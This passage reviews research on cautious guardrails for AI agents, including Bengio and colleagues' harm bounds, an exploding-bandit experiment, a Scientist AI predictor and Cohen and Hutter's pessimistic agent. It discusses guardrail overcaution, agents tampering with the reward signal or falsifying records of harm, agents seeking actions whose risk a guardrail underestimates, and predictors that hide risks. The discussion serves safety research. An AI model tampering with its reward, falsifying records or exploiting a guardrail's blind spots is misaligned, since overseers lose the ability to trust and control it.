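then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory is in the set at every step. The highest chance of harm in the set is then never below the true chance.

With α = 0.1, the set contains only theories 1 and 2, so the estimate is 10% and the guardrail allows the action. With α = 0.05, theory 3 joins the set and the guardrail blocks the action. With α = 0.02, theory 4 joins too, and the estimate rises to 90%. The guarantee may need a far smaller α than any of these. If the true theory has a prior of 1 in 1,000 and the designer accepts a 5% risk of failure, α must be below 0.00005. Any theory with a probability of at least 0.005% can then block an action.

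Another bound needs no cut-off. It is the largest product of any theory's probability and its chance of harm, divided by δP*. In this example it would be 0.04 / 0.00005 = 800, which is useless as an upper limit on a probability.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these guardrails on a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses one of ten actions and receives a random reward. Each action has ten yes-or-no features, and a hidden list of ten zeros and ones determines which features add to the reward. Each of the 1,024 possible lists is a theory, and all have equal prior probability. If a single reward exceeds a threshold, the bandit explodes and the episode ends, so the most rewarding actions are also the most dangerous. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes of at most 25 steps for each setting.

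With α close to 0, the plausible-set guardrail rejected almost all actions, so explosions were rare but the agent earned little reward. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and the bandit often exploded. At intermediate values, it performed much like a guardrail that averaged over the theories, sometimes with more explosions and less reward, and sometimes with fewer explosions and more reward. The guardrail designed for independent observations was about as strict as the plausible-set guardrail with a low α.

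The paper doesn't report how many harmless actions the guardrails refused, so the effect of excess caution is visible only in the lost reward. With 1,024 equally likely theories and a 5% risk of failure, the theorem requires α to be below about 0.00005, well within the range where a guardrail is likely to reject almost everything.

A separate test measured how often the estimate was at least as high as the true chance of harm. For larger values of α, this happened much more often than the theorem guarantees. But for actions whose true chance of harm was 50%, the estimate was usually too low when α was large. The good overall figure came from less dangerous actions, where an underestimate would have mattered less.

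Even a perfect estimate of each action's risk doesn't make a whole episode safe. In one experiment, a guardrail given the true theory still allowed many explosions with a threshold of 10%. An agent that takes a 10% risk of an explosion 25 times has a 93% chance of causing at least one.

When the guardrail rejects every action, the episode ends. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution first among their open problems and suggest having a mentor demonstrate harmless behaviour, as in Cohen and Hutter's work. They also worry that an agent could learn to find actions whose risk the guardrail underestimates.

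### Screening actions with a cautious predictor

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) later included this guardrail in a larger design called Scientist AI, a system that would predict what happens without pursuing goals of its own. The paper argues that the system should keep several competing theories, giving more weight to simpler ones that fit the data, because settling on one can make it confidently wrong.

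*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) works out how the predictor would screen outputs, including its own answers. The predictor estimates the probability p of a specified harm with and without the answer's release. The system withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm, log(p / (1 − p)), by a set amount or more. Doubling a small risk therefore counts about the same whether it rises from 1% to 2% or from one in a million to two in a million.

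This guardrail uses the predictor's average over theories rather than the most alarming theory. In the table above, it would use 9.4% instead of 50% or 90%. It should therefore block fewer harmless actions, but an unlikely theory has much less influence, even if it is true.

The main theorem concerns a different danger, that training might produce a predictor that systematically hides risks. For harms that would require many coordinated underestimates, the 2026 paper argues that few possible predictors make exactly those mistakes, and that training won't favour them if it never rewards predictions for their effects on the world. The probability of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most the largest share of dangerous predictors among untrained ones with similar prediction error, multiplied by the factor by which training can increase that share. Nobody can compute either number directly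 in practice, so the theorem mostly clarifies what a safety case would have to establish.

The guarantee measures harm by the ideal Bayesian posterior rather than by actual outcomes, so a predictor can meet the standard and still miss a hazard if the data contain too little information about it. The paper also assumes that withholding an answer is safe and that many small permitted risks don't add up to a large one. The exploding bandit shows why the second assumption needs checking.

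Each of these methods has a setting for how cautious to be, which is β, L, α or a threshold. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts such a setting while the system is in use, and gives formal guarantees on how often violations occur. It builds on penalties for actions that greatly change what an agent could achieve under other rewards. Limiting the rate of violations is useful when people can repair the mistakes, but less useful when the first violation is fatal.

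### When the reward or the record of harm is wrong

An agent that learns from a reward signal might conclude that it should tamper with the signal. Cohen and Hutter imagine operators who type in a reward based on how satisfied they are. One world-model predicts that reward follows their satisfaction, and another that it follows whatever number someone types. Both fit the data equally well until someone interferes with the keyboard. An agent that averages over the models could find it worthwhile to seize the keyboard as an experiment. If a pessimistic agent has both models in its set, it values seizing the keyboard at no more than the value under the first model, which is presumably low. Cohen and Hutter present this as an informal argument and warn against relying on it.

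The 2024 harm bound has the same ambiguity between actual and recorded harm. A theory of actual harm and a theory of recorded harm agree as long as the records are accurate. With a low enough α, both stay in the set with high probability, so the guardrail can block a first attempt to falsify the records if the true theory counts tampering as harm. Once the records are false, they become evidence against the true theory.

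### If the truth is not in the set

Cohen and Hutter's theorem and the harm bound both require the true hypothesis to have positive prior probability. If that probability halves, the designer has to halve 1 − β or α to keep the same guarantee. But she doesn't know which hypothesis is true, so she doesn't know its prior probability and can't be sure that any particular setting is strict enough.

If the true theory has a prior of 0, more data may not help. In an example from the 2024 paper, someone tosses a fair coin, but the only theories are that it favours heads or that it favours tails by the same amount. Suppose that each theory puts the bias at 70%. Whenever heads are five ahead, the odds are about 69 to 1 for the first theory, and the odds reverse whenever tails are five ahead. Both situations keep recurring, so a guardrail built on these theories could keep switching between confidence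 in one false theory and confidence in the other.

Cohen and Hutter can reduce this risk by including every world-model that a computer could simulate, but this also makes their agent impossible to run. A practical guardrail would have to use far fewer world-models, so it would be more likely to leave out the true one.

The two results also differ on Alice's forgotten lava. The harm bound protects her only if driving onto lava is harmful under some plausible theory. Cohen and Hutter's agent doesn't need anyone to have thought of lava, because its set includes a world in which touching lava ends all reward. But the agent must be able to tell when it has reached something new. If its only sensor labels lava as dirt, it can't distinguish driving onto lava from driving onto dirt, which it has done many times.
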